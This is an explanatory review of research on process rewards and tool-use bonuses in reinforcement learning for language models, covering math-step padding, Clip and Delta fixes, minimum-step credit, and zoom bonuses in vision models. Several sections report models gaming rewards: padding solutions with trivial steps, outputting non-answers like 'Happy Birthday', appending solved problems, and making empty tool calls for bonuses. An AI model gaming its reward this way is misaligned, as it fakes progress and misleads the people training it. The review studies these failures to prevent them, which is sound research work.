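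total reward = a × (sum of step scores) + b × (1 for a correct final answer, otherwise 0).

Gao and colleagues set a to 1 and b to 5. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a different mixture, λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × answer reward, where the process reward is the proportion of correct steps. This limits the contribution of the step scores to λ, however long the solution is, whereas a plain sum has no such limit.

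### Padding with trivial steps

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The model solved 24.9% of the problems before training and 30.6% after training on the answer reward alone. When they added the sum of the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, and the responses grew longer and contained far more steps.

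One response, to a question about a number sequence, began with outline headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It ended with steps of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146.42, so the response must have had more than 140 steps, since no step can score above 1. Even the emoji steps had positive scores, so adding another step always increased the total reward.

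Padding can add more reward than a correct answer does. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9 each, and a correct answer earns 1. The solution earns 3.6 + 1 = 4.6. Adding ten trivial steps at 0.9 each raises the total to 13.6 without improving the solution. If the padded solution ends in a wrong answer, it still earns 12.6, nearly three times as much as the short correct one. Raising the answer reward to 5 doesn't fix this, since the short solution then earns only 8.6.

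Small scoring errors can also have large effects on the policy. Training often penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model, with a penalty weight β. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each step's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 0.1, a step whose score is 0.2 too high becomes e², or about 7.4, times too likely relative to its alternatives.

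Two familiar remedies, dividing the score by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed penalty per step, don't reliably prevent rewards for padding. Gao and colleagues padded solutions artificially, for example by repeating a middle step or the last sentence, and found that the padded version could still score higher than the original under either remedy.

### Capping scores and paying differences

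The first repair that Gao and colleagues propose, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

step reward = min(score − η, 0).

With η = 0.9, a trivial step that scores 0.9 gets no reward. The four-step solution and the padded correct solution each get 1 for their correct answers, and the padded wrong one gets 0. With η = 0.95, each trivial step lowers the total by 0.05, so ten of them lower it by 0.5. The subtraction is essential because if the rule only capped scores at 0.5, ten trivial steps would still add 5 points.

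The second repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no step reward, because the answer reward covers it, and the second-last step keeps its full score. For the four-step solution, the step rewards are 0, 0, 0.9 and 0. Adding ten more steps scored 0.9 only adds zeros, so the step rewards still total 0.9. The intermediate scores cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, although the subtraction runs in the opposite direction. The short and padded correct solutions both earn 1.9, and the padded wrong one earns 0.9.

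Delta still leaves an incentive to add trivial steps, which these totals don't show. The team trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which credits each token with the rewards that come after it. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta, every step except the last gets credit equal to its own score plus the answer reward, while the last step gets only the answer reward. A model that is ready to answer can therefore get 0.9 more credit by first writing a trivial step that scores 0.9. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because Clip changes a score of 0.9 to 0.

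The table gives accuracy on MATH for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. "Most likely" means the model always picks its most probable next token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most likely | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer reward only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus summed step scores, after one pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
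| Plus Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little benefit beyond the answer reward. Gao and colleagues tried the combined repair on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with the answer reward alone, it raised accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points when answers were sampled. When the models always chose the most likely token, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9. Gao and colleagues give no error ranges, so some of these differences may be noise, though the sampled scores rose on all six models.

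They also tested a model that scores only complete solutions. Adding its score to the answer reward left accuracy at 30.57%, which makes sense because the answers could already be checked directly during training.

### Valuing a solution by its weakest step

When people use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they often rate each solution by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, apply the same idea to training. If a solution has n steps with scores r₁ to rₙ, and step w has the lowest score, then the value credited to step t is

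- min(r_t, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w
- 0 if t > w.

If the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the first two steps get a credit of 0.4 and the third gets 0. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Adding ten steps that score 0.9 leaves it at 0.4, and those steps get no credit. In the four-step example, where every score is 0.9, the minimum is 0.9 with or without the padding.

The method multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weight of step i, whose score is rᵢ, is exp(−rᵢ/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all steps. With a small temperature T (the main experiments used 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. The rest of the training code can stay as it is.

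Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. When the step scores were summed, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had an answer reward. By training step 80, the average over five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to write about how to approach a problem without solving it, because the process reward model gave planning steps high scores and incorrect calculations negative ones.

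With the minimum, the same model averaged 49.3% using step scores alone, 48.3% using answer rewards alone, and 53.3% using a mixture of step scores and answer rewards, with the latter on a tenth of the problems. Most of the mixture's gain over answer rewards alone comes from the AMC23 benchmark, where it scored 82.5% and answer rewards scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and answer rewards 45.3%. The mixture also beat answer rewards on the two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points over all five benchmarks. On one benchmark, step scores reached the same accuracy as answer rewards in about 30% of the training steps.

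The minimum stops padding but can reward responses with too few steps. A one-step response needs only one high score. If "Thank you" scores 0.9 and the weakest step of a real solution scores 0.4, "Thank you" earns the higher reward. Such non-answers appeared in every run that used step scores alone. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B they began at step 270, with responses such as "Happy Birthday" or no text at all. The process reward model scores a step without seeing what follows, so the score can't reflect the missing solution. Cheng and colleagues report each run's best saved checkpoint, so the 49.3% doesn't reflect this later failure. Adding answer rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented the failure in the main runs.

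### Whether step rewards still add anything

Some work from 2026 finds that step rewards can beat answer rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model without human labels or known answers. They inserted "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps of several solutions and used the probability that a language model gave to those marks as the training signal. They then used the trained reward model with Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule.

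Average accuracy over three benchmarks was about 4 points higher with these step rewards than with answer rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and about 1.7 points higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Neither run showed signs of reward hacking, whereas training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a process reward model trained on human labels collapsed within 50 iterations. On a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, training with either process reward model eventually failed. Gadetsky and colleagues built their scorer on a 14-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may come from a larger model's judgement and not from scoring step by step.

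*ScalePRM* (2025) also reports higher accuracy than with answer rewards, using a process reward model that writes out its reasoning before it scores. The improvement depended on strict format rules. Without them, the policy attempted the given problem and then appended a different, already solved problem. Its training reward reached the maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while its benchmark accuracy fell to nearly zero.

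Results outside mathematics are also mixed. In data analysis, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports higher accuracy with step rewards than with outcome rewards alone. In video editing, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that the process reward continued to rise after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, because the model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result.

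The strongest evidence against step rewards concerns the computing they require. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares methods given the same amount of computing. Its main step reward is calculated by cutting a solution at five points and sampling four continuations from each. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point, and each segment's reward is the change in that estimate. A trivial segment therefore receives about zero, so padding a solution brings no benefit.

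After the same number of updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 1.5 points more accurate with the step reward than with answer rewards alone. But the continuations used 91% of all the tokens generated. With an equal number of tokens, training made 50 updates with the step reward and 584 without it, and the model was 14.3 points less accurate with the step reward. Equal training time is a more favorable comparison for the step reward because generating text in bulk is fast, but the model was still 7.8 points less accurate. Sampling one continuation per cut reduced the deficit at equal time to 2.2 points.

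In another test with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues trained four versions of the step reward for as long as the answer reward took to use up its token budget. None beat the answer reward, and the two closest trailed it by 1.1 points. They also tried predicting the chance of success from the model's internal state, which needs no continuations. One version of this finished 0.7 points ahead at equal tokens and 0.7 points behind at equal training time.

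A well-designed step reward can also lower accuracy if its weight is too high. In a separate comparison with the same number of updates, small weights made no appreciable difference to accuracy, while a weight of 5 lowered it by 12.4 points. Responses did not get longer, so padding was not the cause. The reward still pointed in the right direction on new samples. Singh and colleagues suggest the model over-optimised the reward.

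These results don't directly contradict the gains reported by Cheng and Gadetsky and their colleagues, because Singh and colleagues did not include a separately trained process reward model in their comparisons at equal computing. Such a model scores a step without sampling continuations, so it needs much less computing to run. However, the claim that step scores need only 30% of the training steps leaves out the time spent on scoring and the work of labelling PRM800K. A fair test would give a trained process reward model and a well-tuned answer reward the same amount of computing. Tuning matters because the differences are small. On another model, Qwen3-0.6B, Singh and colleagues gained 1.9 points with answer rewards alone by doubling the learning rate.

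## A bonus for zooming in on images

In mathematics, trivial steps earned reward because a scoring network overrated them. A tool bonus can have the same effect without any scoring error, since the model earns it for calling a tool regardless of what the call returns. In the clearest example, Kim and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about pictures under several conditions. In one condition the model earned a bonus for zooming in, in another it could zoom without a bonus, and in a third it could not zoom.

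### Why models stop zooming

Designers add a tool bonus because a model often stops using a new tool before it has learned how to use it. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a general-purpose model two tools, one for cropping images and one for selecting frames from a video. At the start of training, the model called a tool in 20.2% of rollouts, and about 40% of those rollouts ran into an error. Its accuracy was 23.2% when it used a tool and 49.5% when it reasoned in text alone, though this gap doesn't measure the tools' benefit because the model may have used them on harder questions. Because accuracy was lower with tools, the task reward made tool calls less likely, which left the model with less practice at them. Su and colleagues call this a learning trap.

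After training on 7,500 worked examples, most with tool calls, the model used tools in about 55% of rollouts, but 240 steps of training on the task reward brought this down to zero. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) concludes that teaching a model to zoom takes either expensive worked examples or an extra reward. Su and colleagues' result suggests that the examples alone may not be enough.

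Other teams report similar declines. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained only for accuracy often skipped its tools, and its occasional zooms did not materially change the answer. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) describes a collapse under a reward weighted 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for format, and suggests that a tool bonus might have delayed it.

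Tool use can collapse because the model is losing a skill it needs or because it is dropping a tool that doesn't help. The selection rate falls in the same way in both cases, and a bonus raises it in both.

### Two formulas for the bonus

Kim and colleagues tested two published bonuses. The first is the DeepEyes tool bonus, which they write as

reward = C + λ × C × U.

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the size of the bonus. U is 1 if the rollout contains at least one zoom and 0 otherwise, so additional zooms don't increase the bonus. The original DeepEyes reward also has a term for correct formatting.

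The second is the curiosity reward from *Pixel Reasoner*:

reward = C + α × max(H − u, 0) × U + β × min(N − n, 0).

Here u is the share of rollouts on the same question that use a tool, and n is the number of calls in the rollout being scored. The bonus applies only while u is below a target H, and the last term penalizes calls beyond a limit N. Su and colleagues set α to 0.5, H to 0.3, β to 0.05 and N to 1, and sampled eight rollouts per question. If one of the eight uses a tool, its bonus is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125) = 0.0875. If two do, each gets 0.025, and if three or more do, the bonus is zero. Each call after the first subtracts 0.05 from the reward.

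Unlike the DeepEyes bonus, the curiosity reward also goes to wrong answers, but it is designed to disappear once the model uses the tool regularly. In the *Pixel Reasoner* experiments, the selection rate fell for about 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to around 80%. The bonus stops once the rate on a question reaches 30%, so the task reward probably drove much of the later rise. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 2.5 points higher than without the bonus.

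Fading the bonus did not prevent empty tool calls. Su and colleagues also trained a model on worked examples that contained no mistakes or corrections. This model made tool calls that failed, ignored the error messages and reached correct answers by reasoning in text, so it earned both the bonus and the task reward. The researchers call this reward hacking.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a third design, which compares the number of calls with a target that a larger model sets in advance for each question. The Qwen team added it because early versions tended to make a single call however complex the task was.

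### Five training runs

The main experiment uses Mini-o3, a model with about 7 billion parameters that can reason, zoom and reason again before it answers. To zoom, it writes the coordinates of a rectangle in the original image or in an earlier crop, and the enlarged region becomes part of its input. It had learned to do this before the experiment began.

Kim and colleagues trained Mini-o3 further on 1,200 questions about 3D space, such as which object is higher, which is further away or which way something faces. They tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions of this kind. Looking closely at a small object sometimes helps, but the answer usually depends on how objects relate across the whole picture. Mini-o3 scored 54.5% before the extra training. All scores are averages over eight answers to each question.

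Two of the runs add entropy regularization, which rewards the model for keeping its choice of words varied. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token is certain. Training added the average entropy of a rollout to the objective, with a weight of

0.03 × max(0.9 − current entropy, 0).

The weight is 0.012 at an entropy of 0.5 and zero at 0.9 or above. Kim and colleagues first tried fixed weights, but small ones had almost no effect, and large ones could make the model mix languages or repeat itself.

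| Training run | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Rollouts with a zoom, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 59.2% | about 20% to 2% |
| Zoom banned | 58.1% | 0% throughout |
| DeepEyes tool bonus | 59.9% | about 20% to 100% |
| Entropy regularization | 62.9% | about 20% to 3% |
| Zoom banned, entropy regularization | 57.8% | 0% throughout |

Without a bonus, accuracy rose but the model nearly stopped zooming, a pattern Kim and colleagues call tool-use collapse. They suspect that training favours direct answers because these are shorter and don't require the model to interpret a crop. Their training method already avoided two known biases against long rollouts, so those biases can't be the whole explanation.

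The bonus run scored 0.7 points higher than the no-bonus run, a difference of about 37 questions out of 5,250. Marking errors could be that large. A second model marks each response by identifying which option it supports, and human checkers disagreed with that model on 3 of 128 responses from the no-bonus run and 8 of 128 from the bonus run.

The curiosity reward produced much the same result. The selection rate reached nearly 100% within 20 steps, and accuracy again improved only marginally. Such a high rate is hard to explain from the formula, which gives no bonus once 30% of the rollouts on a question contain a zoom. The penalty starts only at the second call, so nothing in the formula brings the rate back down, but that doesn't explain why it climbed so far.

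### How a small bonus can dominate

Kim and colleagues took λ from the DeepEyes work and don't state its value. In some groups of rollouts, the value doesn't affect the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In the earlier example, where every answer was correct and half the rollouts used the tool, the advantages were +1 and −1 whether the bonus was 0.1 or 0.01.

The bonus also cancels when the split is uneven. If a share q of the correct rollouts contains a zoom and the bonus is b, then

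- the mean reward is 1 + qb
- the standard deviation is b√(q(1 − q))
- the advantage with a zoom is √((1 − q)/q)
- the advantage without a zoom is −√(q/(1 − q)).

The bonus b does not appear in either advantage. If only one rollout in eight contains a zoom, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If seven do, each gets +0.38 and the one without a zoom gets −2.65. Training therefore strongly reinforces zooms early on, when they are rare, and strongly discourages direct answers later, when those have become rare. This effect disappears only when all eight rollouts make the same choice.

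*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for groups that agree on an answer. The cancellation fails only when the bonus is tiny, because training code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a similar result for groups in which every rollout fails. The DeepEyes bonus can't have this effect on failed groups, since wrong answers never earn it, but the curiosity reward can. If all eight answers are wrong and one rollout zooms in once, that rollout gets the same +2.65.

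The size of the bonus matters when a group contains both right and wrong answers. In a group of four correct rollouts, two of them with a zoom, and four wrong ones, a DeepEyes bonus of 0.1 gives advantages of +1.09 for a correct answer with a zoom, +0.90 for a correct answer without one, and −1.00 for a wrong answer. Zooming therefore raises the advantage of a correct answer by 0.19, compared with 2 in the evenly split all-correct group. With a bonus of 0.01, the difference falls to 0.02. One all-correct group can therefore push the policy towards zooming as hard as about ten mixed groups with the larger bonus, or about a hundred with the smaller one.

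How much this affects training depends on how often the rollouts in a group agree. If every rollout had an independent 55% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct in only 0.8% of groups. But questions vary in difficulty, and a model gets some right nearly every time. When Su and colleagues trained without a method for reusing informative examples, the share of questions whose rollouts all earned equal rewards rose to 90%. That figure includes questions on which every answer was wrong.

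The training algorithm also matters. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three common algorithms by how they treat the standard deviation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO changes which groups contribute to training. Kim and colleagues used DAPO and rejected groups whose rewards were all identical.

Without a bonus, that filter removes every all-correct group. If the filter compares total rewards, as Kim and colleagues' description suggests, a bonus keeps the all-correct groups in which only some rollouts contain a zoom, and training can learn only to zoom from those groups. If the filter looked only at correctness, it would still remove them, and the bonus could work only through groups with both correct and incorrect answers. Kim and colleagues don't report how many groups of each kind they trained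 on, so the calculation shows how a small bonus could push zooming to 100%, but not that it did so in their run.

Without the division, a small bonus would again have only a small influence. In the evenly split group, a bonus of 0.01 would give advantages of only +0.005 and −0.005. But leaving out the division can also stop a model from learning from useful small rewards. In *GDPO* (2026), a model trained to call tools with ordinary GRPO produced the required format 76% of the time. The model trained without the division never produced it, and its average accuracy was about a point lower.

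### More zooms on the same places

A model that zooms in every rollout might still benefit from zooming by looking at more of the picture. To check this, Kim and colleagues took saved versions of the model from step 40 and sampled 50 rollouts per training question from each. They measured how much the crops for a question overlapped by dividing the area two crops share by the total area they cover. A value of 1 means the crops are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

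The bonus run made about three times as many crops per question as the no-bonus run, but the average overlap was almost the same, at 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without it. With entropy regularization it was 0.494. Two rectangles of equal size share about 72% of their area at an overlap of 0.557 and about 66% at 0.494, so the crops in the entropy run covered somewhat more varied areas. The crops were about equally relevant to the question in all three runs, judging by how well an image-matching model paired them with the question's nouns.

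In one example, the question was whether a man is facing a dressing room or a baby. The model trained without the bonus mostly zoomed in on the man's upper body, while the model trained with entropy regularization also zoomed in on the stroller. Over training, the text written before each crop became more repetitive both with and without the bonus, but it became steadily shorter only with the bonus.

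On CV-Bench-3D, which tests depth and distance, Mini-o3 scored 77.6% before the extra training. Training without a bonus lowered this to 76.7% and training with the bonus to 74.5%, while entropy regularization raised it to 78.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general-purpose model Mini-o3 was built from, scored 82.9%, but Kim and colleagues took that figure from another paper, so the testing conditions may differ. If the scores are comparable, learning to zoom had already lowered Mini-o3's score by about five points, and the bonus lowered it further.

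The bonus's effect on how often the model zooms is better established than its effect on accuracy. On a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, the model initially zoomed in on the image in about 40% of rollouts. That rate again fell to nearly zero without the bonus and rose to 100% with it.

The same pattern appeared in a medical test with a different model and different tools. Kim and colleagues trained OpenThinkIMG, whose tools include text recognition, object detection and outlining parts of an image, on questions about radiology images. The model almost always used tools when given a bonus, but its tool use declined without one. Accuracy was 46.34% with no bonus, 47.23% with the bonus and 48.78% with entropy regularization, the same order as on 3DSRBench. The gaps are small and reported without error ranges.

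### Whether early zooms helped

The model trained without the bonus had almost stopped zooming by the end, yet it scored 1.1 points more than the model that could never zoom. With entropy regularization, the gap was 5.1 points (62.9% with the tool available and 57.8% with it banned). Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding. In their explanation, early zooms expose the model to more of the picture and to more varied reasoning, and what it learns from them remains after it stops zooming.

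The 5.1-point gap is better evidence than the 1.1-point gap. If zooms occur in 3% of rollouts, they can raise accuracy by at most 3 points, even if every zoom turns a wrong answer into a right one. Zooms at the end therefore leave at least 2 of the 5.1 points unexplained. This assumes the model zoomed about as often on the test as in training, where Kim and colleagues measured the 3%. Zooms in 2% of rollouts could in principle account for the whole 1.1-point gap. More varied text can't explain the 5.1-point gap on its own either, because entropy regularization slightly lowered accuracy when the tool was banned.

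In another run, Kim and colleagues used entropy regularization for the first 60 steps and then switched it off. Accuracy was still 62.5%, so most of the gain came from early training. But this run only removed the pressure to explore, and the model could still zoom. They don't report a more direct test of scaffolding, which would let the model zoom for 60 steps and then ban the tool.

Mini-o3 had learned to rely on crops before the experiment. The models that could not zoom may therefore have scored low partly because the ban disrupted how they already worked, and not only because they missed whatever early zooms teach. Repeating the experiment with a model that had never learned to zoom would help separate these two causes.

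The 62.9% may also be somewhat too high. It is the run's best score on 3DSRBench during training, whereas Kim and colleagues describe the no-bonus and bonus scores as the level at which training settled or ended. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good a model is. The 57.8% is also a best score, so the 5.1-point gap compares two scores chosen the same way, but the 3.7-point lead over the no-bonus run may not. Kim and colleagues report no repeats of any run, and all five runs start from the same model.

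### Removing the bonus and removing the tool

The bonus added an estimated 0.7 points, the difference between the bonus and no-bonus runs. Access to the tool added an estimated 1.1 points, the difference between the no-bonus and banned runs. Neither figure measures how much the finished model benefits from zooming. The model that zooms every time might do much worse without the tool, yet even with it be no more accurate than a model that never came to depend on it. Measuring the benefit to the finished model requires testing the same trained model with and without the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) does this and uses the results to count the answers that zooming corrects and those it spoils.

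The original DeepEyes experiments show that removing only the bonus can be misleading. Zheng and colleagues tested their models on visual search, which involves finding a small target in a large picture. Visual search benchmarks include V* and HR-Bench, which has two versions, with larger images in the 8K version.

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
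| Zoom available, no bonus | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Bonus for any answer | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Bonus for correct answers only | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |
| Text reasoning only, no zoom | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |

On HR-Bench 4K, the model trained without any zoom tool scored 75.4%, slightly more than the full DeepEyes model. The model trained with the tool but without the bonus scored 21.7 points below the full model and 15.4 points below the starting model. It had stopped zooming, but that can't explain why it finished below the starting model, since the model without a zoom tool improved. Something else must have gone wrong in that run, and anyone comparing the runs with and without the bonus would credit the bonus with avoiding it.

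The DeepEyes model outscored the model trained without a zoom tool by 11.8 points on HR-Bench 8K and by 1.6 points on V*. So the clearest evidence that zooming helped comes from the largest images, where a target can be too small to make out until the model enlarges it. The objects in 3DSRBench vary much more in size, and many are clear enough without zooming.

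## Separating what the tool adds from what the model has learned

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested models with and without a tool throughout training, using a method they call MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose). They saved checkpoints (copies of a model) at regular intervals and gave each one the same questions twice. In the tool-free test, the model answered from the original picture. In the tool-available test, its instructions also described a zoom tool, which it could call or ignore.

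The first quantity in MED is the gap between the two results:

gap = accuracy with the tool available − tool-free accuracy.

The rise in a model's accuracy with the tool equals the rise in its accuracy without the tool plus the change in the gap between the two accuracies. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 60% without the tool and from 52% to 65% with it. Of the 13-point rise with the tool, 10 points remain when the tool is taken away, and 3 come from the gap widening from 2 points to 5.

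### Four ways to change an answer

A gap near zero could mean that the tool seldom affects an answer, or that it spoils as many answers as it corrects. To tell these apart, MED divides the gap into four terms, each a share of all questions. In two of them, "schema" means the written description of the tool.

- **Call gain:** the model is wrong without the tool and right after calling it.
- **Schema gain:** the model is wrong in the tool-free test and right when the tool is available, although it doesn't call it.
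- **Call harm:** the model is right without the tool and wrong after calling it.
- **Schema harm:** the model is right in the tool-free test and wrong when the tool is available, although it doesn't call it.

The gap is the sum of the two gains minus the sum of the two harms.

A tool that the model never calls can still affect its answers, because the description changes the text the model reads. Each term is also a product of three factors. For call gain, they are

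share of questions failed without the tool × call rate on those questions × share of those calls followed by a right answer.

Ma and colleagues name the factors mass, policy and quality, where "policy" means only how often the model calls the tool. Call harm has the same structure, but it starts from the questions the model gets right without the tool, and its last factor is a break rate (the share of calls followed by a wrong answer) instead of the fix rate used in call gain. The schema terms replace the call rate with the share of questions on which the model makes no call.

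### Twice the calls and no benefit

In an example with invented numbers, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right without the tool. Training then doubles how often the model calls the tool and changes nothing else. Both schema terms are zero.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions failed without the tool | 400 | 400 |
| Call rate on these | 20% | 40% |
| Fix rate | 15% | 15% |
| **Answers corrected** | **12** | **24** |
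| Questions right without the tool | 600 | 600 |
| Call rate on these | 20% | 40% |
| Break rate | 10% | 10% |
| **Answers spoiled** | **12** | **24** |
| Right answers with the tool available | 600 | 600 |

Call gain doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 points, but call harm doubles too, and accuracy stays at 60%. Counting only the corrected answers would therefore make the tool look twice as useful as before. If the model called the tool on every question, as Kim and colleagues' model did after training with a bonus, it would correct 60 answers and spoil 60, leaving accuracy unchanged.

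With a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool, the average reward would rise from 0.612 to 0.624. After the doubling, 240 answers receive the bonus, and 216 of them are to questions that the model gets right without the tool. So 90% of the bonuses go to calls that could not have improved the answer.

When the model calls the tool equally often on questions it would get right without it and questions it would fail, calling raises accuracy only if the fix rate divided by the break rate exceeds the ratio of right to failed questions. That threshold is 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 4 at 80%, so indiscriminate calls become harder to justify as the model's accuracy without the tool rises. Selective calls avoid this problem. If all 200 extra calls in the example had gone to failed questions, the tool would have corrected 42 answers and spoiled 12, raising accuracy to 63%.

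### Harm falls and gain stalls

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 billion). Only Qwen3-VL had learned to crop and zoom before the experiment. The training set had 14,745 questions, mostly about fine detail in large pictures. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for using the tool. The team tested 21 checkpoints of each model, including the starting point, on six benchmarks: V*, the two versions of HR-Bench, and three difficulty levels of VisualProbe, another visual search test.

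The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The gaps come from unrounded accuracies.

| | Qwen2.5-VL, start | Qwen2.5-VL, end | Qwen3-VL, start | Qwen3-VL, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
| Gap, in points | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.3 | +4.9 |
| Fix rate | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
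| Break rate | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

Both models improved by at least 15 points without the tool. To compare this improvement with the tool's contribution, Ma and colleagues calculate a tool contribution ratio. They measure the change in tool-free accuracy since the start and sum it over the whole of training, do the same for the change in the gap, and divide the second total by the sum of both. The ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, from which they conclude that over 70% of the learning came from the models' own abilities.

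That conclusion needs care because the totals count increases and decreases alike. Qwen3-VL's gap shrank during training, so its 0.22 mostly measures a decline in what the tool added, and doesn't mean that the tool supplied 22% of the improvement. Qwen2.5-VL's gap rose by 8.4 points, but the first 6.4 only recovered the accuracy it initially lost from having the tool available. The remaining 2.0 points could be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two final accuracies overlap heavily.

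The break rates explain much of this. At the start, nearly 40% of Qwen2.5-VL's calls on questions it could already answer led to a wrong answer, and by the end fewer than 5% did. The largest reduction in harm for this model came from questions where it didn't call the tool, because it became less sensitive to the tool's description. For Qwen3-VL, most of the reduction came from its tool calls.

Gains did not grow in the same way. Qwen2.5-VL's call gain rose early and then levelled off, while Qwen3-VL's fell throughout training. The changes in the fix rates are also within the uncertainty of the estimates. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use the tool without harming their performance, but did not master it.

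### Whether the crops corrected the answers

A question counts towards call gain if the answer changes from wrong to right after a call, whatever the crop contained. To check how often the crop had helped, two PhD students and the language model Gemini 3 Pro examined all 269 such cases from the final checkpoints. Ma and colleagues counted a call as helpful only when the students and Gemini agreed that it was. By this standard, the tool helped in 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 cases (93%) but only 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 (63%).

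Some of the other cases may be chance. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and it calls the tool every time but ignores the crop. On average, 25 answers will change from wrong to right between the two tests and 25 from right to wrong, so MED would record call gain and call harm of 25 points each for a tool with no effect. The models in this experiment always chose their most likely next token, which removes random sampling, but the tool's description and the crop still change the input and can change an uncertain answer in either direction.

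The gap is less affected, because chance gains and losses tend to cancel. But the labels cover only corrected answers, so they don't show how many of the spoiled answers a crop actually caused.

### Adding a bonus of 0.1

In an appendix, Ma and colleagues tested whether a shaping term would change these results. They compared the main runs with two others of the same length. One trained the model without the tool, and the other added 0.1 to the reward when the model called the tool and answered correctly, as in DeepEyes.

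The bonus led Qwen2.5-VL to call the tool much more often, both on questions it failed without the tool and on questions it already answered correctly. Call gain and call harm both rose, and the fix rate improved only modestly. This resembles the invented example, although Ma and colleagues don't quantify how closely the extra gain and harm cancelled out.

Call harm has to be split into its factors because a low value can mean either that a model uses its tool carefully or that it hardly uses it. The version of Qwen2.5-VL from the run without the tool almost stopped calling the tool when it was available in tests, and both call gain and call harm fell nearly to zero. In the main run, Qwen2.5-VL kept calling the tool while its break rate fell.

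On Qwen3-VL, the three kinds of training gave similar results, and both call gain and call harm declined. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training with the tool. A bonus may therefore have the most influence before a model has developed a stable pattern of tool use, which is also when designers are most likely to add one.

### A shrinking set of failures

The fix rate is hard to interpret because the questions it is measured on change during training. As the model learns to answer more questions without the tool, the ones it still gets wrong without it are increasingly the hardest. The fix rate could therefore fall even as the model gets better at using the tool.

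Suppose a model initially fails 400 questions without the tool, 200 of them moderate and 200 hard, and calls the tool on all of them. The tool fixes 30% of the moderate questions and 10% of the hard ones, for an overall fix rate of 20%. Training then teaches the model to answer every moderate question without the tool and raises the fix rate on the hard ones to 15%. Only the hard questions still need the tool, so the overall fix rate falls from 20% to 15%, even though the tool now fixes more of the hard questions than it did before training.

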